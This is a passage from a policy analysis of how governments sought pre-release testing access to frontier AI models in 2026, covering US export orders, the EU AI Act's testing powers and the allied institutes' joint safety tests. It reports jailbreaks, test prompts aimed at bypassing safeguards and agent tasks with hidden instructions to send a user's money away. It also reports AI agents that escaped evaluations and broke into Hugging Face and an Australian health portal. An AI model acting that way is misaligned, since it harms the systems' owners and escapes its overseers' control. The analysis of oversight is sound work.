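- help from Anthropic's technical staff during government tests
- prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and its threat reports before publication
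- computing power and dedicated teams for joint research

Anthropic said these commitments included both existing work and new proposals, but did not say which were which. Its 2024 agreement already covered early access, but access for "designated government partners" may be new. Those partners could include the NSA and other agencies as well as CAISI. Anthropic did not specify how many days they would get, and in its post it made no similar promise to any other government.

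It had also trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

This may have been a large sacrifice for a small improvement in safety. Anthropic found that three less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American export order could not restrict. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily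 strong".

The administration did not publish evidence to the contrary. Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct, saying the company had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company supported a power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair process.

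On 1 July, not all foreign organisations regained the access they had lost. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of Glasswing's "domestic and international partners", although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

### OpenAI agrees to a short list

The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 24 June that the company would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

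A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had already shown them what the model could do and told them it planned a limited release. The Decoder reported that Lutnick still called Altman, apparently to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI was therefore dealing with at least two White House offices and a cabinet secretary more than a month before the testing framework was due.

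Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He added that OpenAI had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026).

In its announcement, OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and "global partners". OpenAI had agreed because it thought a limited preview was the best route to a wide release.

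The announcement described the partners as a group "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean only that OpenAI had sent officials a list, whereas the memo said officials were approving each customer. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman was explaining the arrangement to the people who had to run it.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI was probably right about the law, since nobody has reported a formal order to the company. But according to the administration, Anthropic had turned down a request to pause its release earlier that month, and had then received a letter threatening criminal penalties. Anthropic's two models were still offline when OpenAI received its request, which must have made it harder for OpenAI to refuse. Fear of a similar order can't fully explain OpenAI's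 cooperation, though, because Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic order.

The administration approved a broad launch on 7 July, according to Axios, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. In Fortune (2026), Altman gave qualified support to government testing and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. He did not describe the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the 13-day delay made the model safer.

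### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The June order had called for such a body to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they were real and help distribute fixes. Without one, several companies using powerful models could waste time finding the same flaw, or overwhelm the people who have to fix it.

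CNBC reported that the programme would go further. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, two unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need the government's explicit approval for the organisations on their partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models.

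A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily. Both accounts could be true, because the official denied that the government approves releases, while CNBC's sources described it approving partners. The government could let companies decide when to release a model and still object to particular customers.

The June order is unclear about how much say the government has over who can use a model. It gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing users, but elsewhere it says developers should be able to "collaborate" with the government to select trusted partners. That could mean anything from asking officials for suggestions to giving them a veto. If Altman's memo was accurate, officials had something close to a veto over who could use the GPT-5.6 preview. CNBC's claim that this had become the rule for new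 partners still rests on two anonymous sources.

If they were right, a foreign government seeking early access through one of these programmes would need Washington's consent as well as the developer's. The June order does not require a developer to wait for that consent, but a company that ignored an objection would risk another letter from Commerce.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7, released Kimi K3 on the day of CNBC's report. K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, called this "concerning" and warned that other countries wouldn't follow American rules. One benchmark is weak evidence that the models were equally capable. Still, Washington gains less by keeping an American model from foreign users if they can get a similar one from China.

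### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, three days after the deadline in the June order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and several smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft of the framework for vetting models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Only companies that might take part would see its details. It was unclear whether the draft was final.

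The framework was voluntary, as the order required, and some companies were already doing much of what it set out. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. An attacker could learn from the NSA's tests which hacking skills the government most fears, and a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them. Those reasons don't apply to the basic procedure, such as how long a review lasts, which agency a company should contact or how it can dispute a decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

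The framework's treatment of open-weight models is also unclear. The June order does not distinguish them from closed models, although restricting access to approved partners only makes sense while the developer controls the weights. Once the developer publishes them, neither it nor the government can take them back.

The June order was public, but allied governments could not tell from public sources whether the framework let a developer show them a model during Washington's 30-day period, or whether they counted as trusted partners afterwards.

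## 2025 to September 2026: the European Union's legal powers and its wait for Mythos

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a law that can compel a developer to hand over a model. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, still had to negotiate for Mythos, and had begun testing it by 10 September 2026, three months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners. The law was little help because the Commission couldn't enforce it until August, and it may not apply to a model that the developer hasn't put on the European market.

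### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to investigate or fine developers. Every developer of such a model must document it, share certain information with the authorities or with companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

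The act classes the most capable models as having "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm, and gives their developers further duties. According to *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, Prighter's online copy of that part of the act, developers must evaluate each model with up-to-date methods, attack it to find its weaknesses and record the results. They must also assess and reduce the risks from developing, selling and using the model.

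Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 to show that they are meeting these duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Under that chapter, signatories must give the AI Office a safety report on each model in the "systemic risk" class by the time they put it on the EU market. Officials can therefore expect the report, which the developer writes itself, at about the same time as customers get the model.

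*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is obeying the act. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because the AI Office can't judge a company without reliable information about its models.

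The Commission can also test a model, which is closer to what AISI does by agreement. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do it, and the developer must provide access. The office must first consult the European AI Board, which brings together the member states. It may evaluate a model only if the documents it received were not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a formal alert from its panel of independent scientists.

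The act itself mentions only programming interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means". In July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spelled out what testers could ask for, including:

- the model's weights
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they are using it
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

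The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers were doing, if confidentiality requires it. The rules allow deeper access than OpenAI or Anthropic has described giving to AISI. In 2025 OpenAI removed safeguards for the British testers and showed them internal guidance, but it decided what to share.

The Commission may find it harder to recruit people to use this access than to demand it. Before appointing an outside expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them. Developers can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

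A developer that refuses access or ignores a request for information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently and give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

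The process takes time because the office will normally request documents, read them, consult the board and set a deadline for access before anyone runs a test. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months, so an evaluation that took a few months could easily produce results for a version Anthropic had already replaced.

Under the July regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, including keeping a model off the market. But it needs a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the act, which is difficult if the act doesn't yet apply to the model. AISI and CAISI can't order such measures, although the US Commerce Department's export letter in June had a similar effect.

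### Models that are not on the EU market

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that two articles of the act exclude models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's reading of the Commission's guidelines, says the duties start when a developer first makes a model available in the EU. The Commission had promised to explain how the duties applied during development, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the guidelines.

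Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who helped draft the act, applied this reading to Mythos in April. She told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market, The Decoder reported. If it had, Caroli said, the company would have had binding obligations.

The guidelines leave the Commission some room to argue, because a developer's own use of a model can count as placing it on the market. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the developer uses the model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. For models that a developer builds into its own AI systems, the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product, but models with systemic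 risk don't qualify.

If a company relies on an unreleased model to write software that it sells in Europe, the Commission could argue that the model is already on the market and ask for its documents. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos internally since February, so the Commission may have been able to make a version of this argument in April, but there is no sign that it did. A court might also reject the argument. The Commission says that its guidelines reflect its own interpretation and are not legally binding.

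It is also unclear whether a restricted release counts as putting a model on the European market. If any of the unnamed countries that Project Glasswing reached in June were in the EU, the Commission could argue that Anthropic had put Mythos on that market, even though hardly anyone there could use it. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, claimed in May that the Commission could get Mythos once its powers began, but he didn't explain whether he had this argument in mind or expected a European release.

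The Commission took a broader view of its powers after models began escaping from tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases where Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A Commission official said in October that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

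Some legal experts disagreed, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. They think the act doesn't cover these incidents because it generally exempts testing before release. The exemption doesn't extend to tests under real-world conditions. The Commission could perhaps argue that an evaluation becomes such a test when the model reaches the open internet, but no court has settled the point.

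Under the official's reading, a developer that kept a dangerous model safely contained would have no obligations to the Commission, which would gain a claim on the model only after it had affected the EU market. This may be a sensible way to deal with negligence, but it would not help a government that wants to know about new models in advance.

### From the first requests to the offer of 1 June

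In April the Commission had no enforcement powers and could only ask Anthropic for the model. Regnier told Politico that the Commission was examining the implications under EU law, and he mentioned the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU, so it seems more relevant to the companies whose software Mythos had found flaws in than to Anthropic.

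Several people who had worked on AI policy were unhappy that the Commission was in this position. Daniel Privitera, who founded the Berlin non-profit KIRA, said Europe had no plan for securing access to the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had advised the Commission on the Code of Practice, wanted agreement on disclosure rules and oversight.

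OpenAI offered the Commission GPT-5.5 in May, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos. The contrast was good publicity for OpenAI and may have put some pressure on Anthropic, though neither company has said so. By 10 September, OpenAI had also given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI released Astra that same month, and Regnier did not say whether ENISA received it before the release or within days afterward.

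Anthropic made its own offer in the last week of May, at a meeting with EU representatives in San Francisco. The Slovak news site info.sk (2026) reported that Regnier confirmed the offer on 1 June and credited the Commission's intensive talks with the company. He said the news was important for getting a clear view of the risks, and that Mythos was not an isolated case because more powerful models were coming.

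The offer was for ENISA and not for the AI Office, so it did little for the Commission as a regulator.

### The dispute over terms

The two sides spent months arguing about the type and scope of ENISA's access, according to Bloomberg. Neither has published its demands. info.sk reported that one sensitive question was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return.

That could refer to something fairly ordinary. Anyone who uses Mythos to search a system for flaws has to show the model how the system works, usually by giving it code. Anthropic monitored how Glasswing members used the model, so an American company could end up with information about weak points in European networks. After 12 June, European officials also knew that the US government was willing to give Anthropic orders at 90 minutes' notice.

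The Commission seems to take this problem seriously, since under its July regulation it can require developers to turn off their logs. But the regulation covers only evaluations by the AI Office or its appointed experts. ENISA was joining a company's programme by invitation and had to negotiate such protections for itself.

It is hard to say how much of the delay the US export order of 12 June caused. The order was in force for 18 days, but more than 100 days passed between the confirmation of the offer and the news that ENISA was testing the model. Bloomberg reported that foreign institutions' access remained unresolved after the White House eased the restrictions, so the US government may have held up the agreement for much longer than the order lasted. But the dispute over terms began before the order and could have taken most of the summer anyway.

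By 10 September Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor, reportedly, AISI had access to. This made the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) slightly out of date. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the company, the US government or the agreement with ENISA ruled out access to the newer model.

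Approved organisations had been using Mythos 5 to find software flaws since June. ENISA could still use it to check software that matters in Europe and that nobody else had examined, but it had missed the early months, when a warning based on its own tests would have been most useful.

### AISI's record and the AI Office's

One defence of Anthropic is that Europe had no public body that could work at the same technical level as the developers, and so had nobody to give the model to. The Decoder argued in April that the company was willing to cooperate, since it had signed the Code of Practice and was in contact with the AI Office under it.

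Britain had built AISI with £100 million of public money. The institute had recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly because it could pay more than normal government rates. The EU's AI Office still had important leadership posts unfilled in autumn 2025. Andras Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales and a hiring process so slow that candidates took other jobs before it ended.

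A developer's engineers have to support outside testers, and every outside body with access is another possible source of leaks. AISI could offer something in return, as it had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws in 2025. The AI Office had no comparable record.

But it is hard to build a testing record without access. Britain had hardly any record when three companies promised it access in June 2023, and AISI built much of its reputation by testing models that developers had chosen to give it.

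The defence is also a better explanation for the AI Office than for ENISA. Project Glasswing was for repairing software, and probably few of its members had a record of evaluating frontier models. ENISA helps defend European networks, so it was at least a plausible member, and Anthropic eventually agreed.

The AI Office has since tried to improve its scientific expertise. It appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and its panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. These experts can advise on an evaluation, and some may carry one out. No one will know whether the office can now test a model as thoroughly as AISI until it tries.

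### First use of the new powers

The AI Office's powers came into force on 2 August, just over three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the attack from a company's blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called Europe's response to the attack "silence".

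The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on the requests on 26 August.

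More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models received another set of questions, on safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how the companies stopped people, or AI systems, from stealing their models
- how much access they gave to outside evaluators
- what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations
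- how they monitored a model's use after release

She did not name the companies. She said some developers had received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

The question about outside evaluators is the most relevant to early access. A full answer could tell the Commission which outsiders, possibly including AISI or CAISI, had tested a model before release, for how long and with which safeguards removed. The Commission would learn this only after the tests had ended. It can ask about testing before release because the duty to assess risk covers a model's development as well as its sale.

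The companies replied, and in early November the office was still analysing their answers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' escapes. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

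This partly supports Benifei's complaint. The Commission was receiving reports, but they didn't give it a reliable picture of events that had already happened. The reporting system would presumably do worse at warning about models still in development.

Virkkunen also told reporters that the act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The act's article on evaluation requires developers to evaluate their models and attack them to find weaknesses, but it does not explicitly require outsiders to do this. The Code of Practice includes specific commitments on independent evaluators, so a company that had not signed it, such as Meta, might not be obliged to use them.

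By early December there was still no public sign that the AI Office had used its power to test a model, or that ENISA had received any Anthropic model newer than Mythos 5. Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step and said investigations were possible. The Commission had not announced that either company had broken the act.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of several organisations that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. But the Commission had reasons for caution. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law in the summer, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A demand for the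 weights of an American model might well get a similar reaction.

### Europe's dependence on American models

The American cut-off in June worried European governments more than Anthropic's slowness had. A company can change its mind, and the Commission can fine it once the act applies. But if the US government forbids an export, a European fine may not secure access to the model. If the Commission had already had its later powers in June and had demanded access to Fable 5, Anthropic would have faced European penalties for refusing and American criminal penalties for complying.

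EU leaders planned to discuss the problem at a summit in Dublin on 13 November. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, said the summit would cover competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and international cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). He had invited Arthur Mensch, who heads Mistral, the French company usually considered Europe's leading AI developer.

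Supporters of sovereignty want Europe to have models that no foreign company or government can take away. In the spring, before the export order, some had called for a European equivalent of Mythos. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said in April that whether such tools would be available on the open market at all had serious consequences for national and European security and sovereignty.

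A strong European developer would help with some of this. An American export order wouldn't cover its models, at least if the developer didn't depend on American technology, and European agencies could use them to repair their own systems. France or the EU could also ask the developer for the sort of early access Washington gets from OpenAI and Anthropic.

It would help less with testing. Mistral's models lag behind the leading American and Chinese ones, so officials who examined them early would learn little about what the next Mythos could do. Catching up would take researchers, as well as computing power and investment that Europe is short of. Even if Mistral did catch up, European companies and ministries would probably keep using American models, and officials couldn't study the particular flaws and safeguards of those models by testing a French one.

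## 2024 to 2026: other allied governments and their network of institutes

Most of the other governments at Bletchley had neither Britain's testing record nor the EU's legal powers. In November 2024 the United States brought many of them together in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which chaired it.

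This is nearly the same group that Britain listed in the Bletchley testing statement, but with Kenya added and Germany and Italy missing. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Germany and Italy were potential members because they had signed the network's founding document in Seoul in May 2024. That September, the US announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being. Germany's cybersecurity agency still held talks with Anthropic before the Mythos launch in 2026, so a government evidently didn't have to be in the network to get a briefing.

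The members agreed to work together on safety research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting test results, and sharing information. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the American fact sheet on the launch, does not mention sharing unreleased models or asking developers for them. Governments and charities also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as faked images.

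In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All ten members stayed, and Britain became the coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

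The network finished its first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and getting the best performance out of a model, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members also published their own papers. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that would help an attacker. France's institute discussed what to test first when time, computing power, expertise or access is short, a problem for most of the network.

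### Three joint tests

The first joint test was a trial to find out whether three teams could run the same test and get the same result. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already published. They used school mathematics problems, questions about a supplied text, and a general knowledge test in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged in its report that some of these tests were probably too easy for current models. The institutes learned that small differences in method could change the results.

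The second test, published in February 2025, examined whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass safeguards. Singapore ran them all on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Australia repeated the Mandarin test, and Japan repeated the Japanese one.

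Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English results. In some languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, a model would warn the user about a harmful request and then partly answer it. An English-speaking tester might never have noticed this. Most results came from a single run, and in most languages only a few people checked the answers.

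The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out a task. Singapore led the first of its two parts, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others asked for something harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

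*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better of the two agents passed an average of about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. An agent could fail by doing something harmful, by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by using a tool incorrectly. Such technical failures were common, so the better agent's 54% failure rate doesn't measure how often it did something harmful.

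The institutes also tried using other AI models to mark the agents' work. Their marks differed from those of human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. The models did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on automatic marking in those languages could conclude that an agent was safer than it was.

Britain led the second part, on hacking. It worked with Australia and the EU's AI Office to run two open-source models on 119 exercises, changing one setting at a time. They found little benefit in letting a model process more than a million tokens per attempt. But nine months later, Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's far higher limit. The tasks were different, but this suggests that lessons from older public models may not apply to the newest ones. A government that had only taken part in the joint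 tests might have set the limit for Mythos far too low.

### Did the network ever get an unreleased model?

The network's joint tests probably did not use unreleased models. The first and second tests each used a published model. Both models in the hacking part of the third test were open-source, and so was one of the two agents in the fraud part. Seah and colleagues don't name the other agent, a closed model, or say whether it was already on sale. It would be surprising if a developer had given several governments an unreleased model for an exercise that was mainly about testing methods.

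Singapore worked with the British and American institutes on the Llama rehearsal, but the two institutes' joint tests of unreleased models in 2024 were a separate arrangement. Those tests depended on the developers' consent, which network membership didn't provide.

Even in the joint tests, some members did much more than others. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) went through the published reports to see who had run the models. Singapore and Britain had led exercises and run models in them, and Australia ran tests in both of the later exercises. France, South Korea and the EU ran some in the third. Canada translated prompts, marked answers and wrote analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Canada chose this role. The United States skipped the third test, though the other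 institutes used its software for part of the work.

Membership did give institutes practice and shared tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. An institute familiar with it could start testing quickly if a developer offered it a model. But Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025, so the network's public testing record ends nine months before Mythos.

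### Japan asks Washington for Mythos

Japan got access to Mythos partly by asking the US government. On 12 May 2026, officials from its three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, during his visit to Japan. *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that the American side said it would look favourably on giving them access. The Japanese government had also asked the United States to give the banks access.

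Before he left on 13 May, Bessent said that Japan's government and financial institutions would have access within two weeks. Kyodo News' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI* reported that Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, described this promise to reporters on 22 May. Anthropic was officially still choosing who could use Mythos, but a US cabinet member was telling an ally when it would receive the model, a month before the Commerce Department's export letter.

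Bessent may only have been passing on Anthropic's plans. The company already hoped to extend access to European and British banks, according to Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). Anthropic was also talking directly to Japanese politicians. On 15 May its head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, met Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity. Taira said that Sellitto had promised full cooperation and called Japan one of the company's most important countries, according to Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*.

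Without waiting for the model, Japan's financial regulator told institutions on 22 May to prepare short-term defences against AI-assisted attacks, including the option of shutting systems down. Major banks received GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model with similar hacking capabilities, in the last week of May.

Katayama said that the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among the organisations Anthropic added to Project Glasswing on 2 June. According to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*, she said Japan was "very grateful" and that it was unacceptable for Japanese institutions to fall behind other countries. Hisashi Matsumoto, the cybersecurity minister, said it was a significant step "that the door opened", referring to Anthropic's decision to extend access to like-minded countries, according to Kyodo News' *Gov't, banks given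 access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. Japan was therefore probably not the only allied government added.

Japan got the model eight weeks after the launch, so it still did not have the kind of early access Britain had. Ministers described the access as a way to protect banks and other systems, but did not say whether Japan's AI safety institute would be able to test the model.

The US export order came ten days later. It did not name the older Mythos Preview, which Japan had presumably received, but Japan may still have lost access, since ENISA could no longer join Glasswing. The Next Web named two organisations as keeping the preview, both American companies, but two examples are too few to show whether Japan kept it.

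Constantin (2026) reported in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that by 27 June, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing had each launched a model as an alternative to the ones Washington had restricted. The launches show that companies saw a chance to sell to customers who had lost access. They don't establish that either model was as capable as Mythos, since a company can easily market its product as a substitute.

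### What the five allies are known to have had

| Country | Part in the joint tests | Access to Mythos or a similar model | Effect of the June 2026 order on existing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Repeated the Japanese test, February 2025 | Banks: GPT-5.5-Cyber, late May 2026. Government and some financial institutions: Mythos, announced 2–3 June | Not established |
| South Korea | Ran variations of the agent test, July 2025 | A telecommunications company apparently had Mythos by June 2026. Government: not established | Not established |
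| Australia | Ran tests in February and July 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Canada | Translation, marking and analysis, 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Singapore | Helped lead all three, 2024–2025 | Not established | Not established |

"Not established" does not mean a government asked for access and failed to get it. Any of these countries could have been among the more than 15 in Anthropic's June expansion, and developers may brief governments privately.

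A good testing record doesn't seem to explain who received Mythos. Singapore had done more of the joint testing than Japan, but of the two, only Japan's access is confirmed. Japan had large banks to protect, its officials wanted the model for defence, and they could ask a visiting treasury secretary for access.

The reported American concerns about the South Korean company's links to China suggest that an ally may need to reassure the US government about its companies as well as its own security.

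### Australia and the health portal

On 23 September 2026, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, at least twelve weeks earlier, and gained unauthorised access to files, Reuters reported.

Delays like this can add up over several stages. The developer may not notice what its agent has done, or may notice and wait to tell the government. Officials may then need time to investigate and close the hole before they announce it. This last delay can be justified, because an early announcement might help other attackers. Leaving the system's owner uninformed is much harder to justify, because an owner who hasn't been told may not know to check which files the agent opened or whether it could get in again.

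Australia was one of the more experienced members of the network. It had drawn on its national science agency, a university and several specialist companies for the Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It had also tested AI agents' hacking skills in July 2025, less than a year before the break-in. That experience might help officials judge what an agent could do, but they couldn't learn from it that one had already entered a government system.

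Early access might not have helped much either. A government that tests a model before release learns what the model can do in those tests, but still depends on the developer to report what its agents do elsewhere. Even the EU, which legally requires these reports, didn't hear about every incident from the developers.

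## 2023 to 2026: governments of the Global South left out of pre-release testing

As of early December 2026, no known agreement let a government in the Global South test a frontier model before its release. ("Global South" loosely covers the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.) India came closest. Anthropic had offered to work with it on testing and was discussing access with its technology ministry, but the institute that would run the tests was not yet operating.

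Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but Britain did not list any of them among the governments at the smaller session on testing. Kenya joined the international network of institutes in 2024 as its only member from the Global South. The network tested models in Kiswahili, one of Kenya's official languages, but probably never tested an unreleased model. Membership did not entitle Kenya to access unreleased models.

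A developer could have privately briefed officials in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa or the African Union without anyone reporting it, so the lack of a published agreement is weak evidence that no briefings took place. It is somewhat better evidence that no testing took place, because governments and developers have usually announced their testing agreements.

### Partnerships for using AI

Some developing countries have signed agreements with leading developers, but for purposes other than pre-release testing. On 17 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a three-year agreement to help bring AI into Rwanda's schools, health system and public services. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's technology ministry (MINICT), likewise describes technical support, training and the deployment of AI in line with the country's development priorities.

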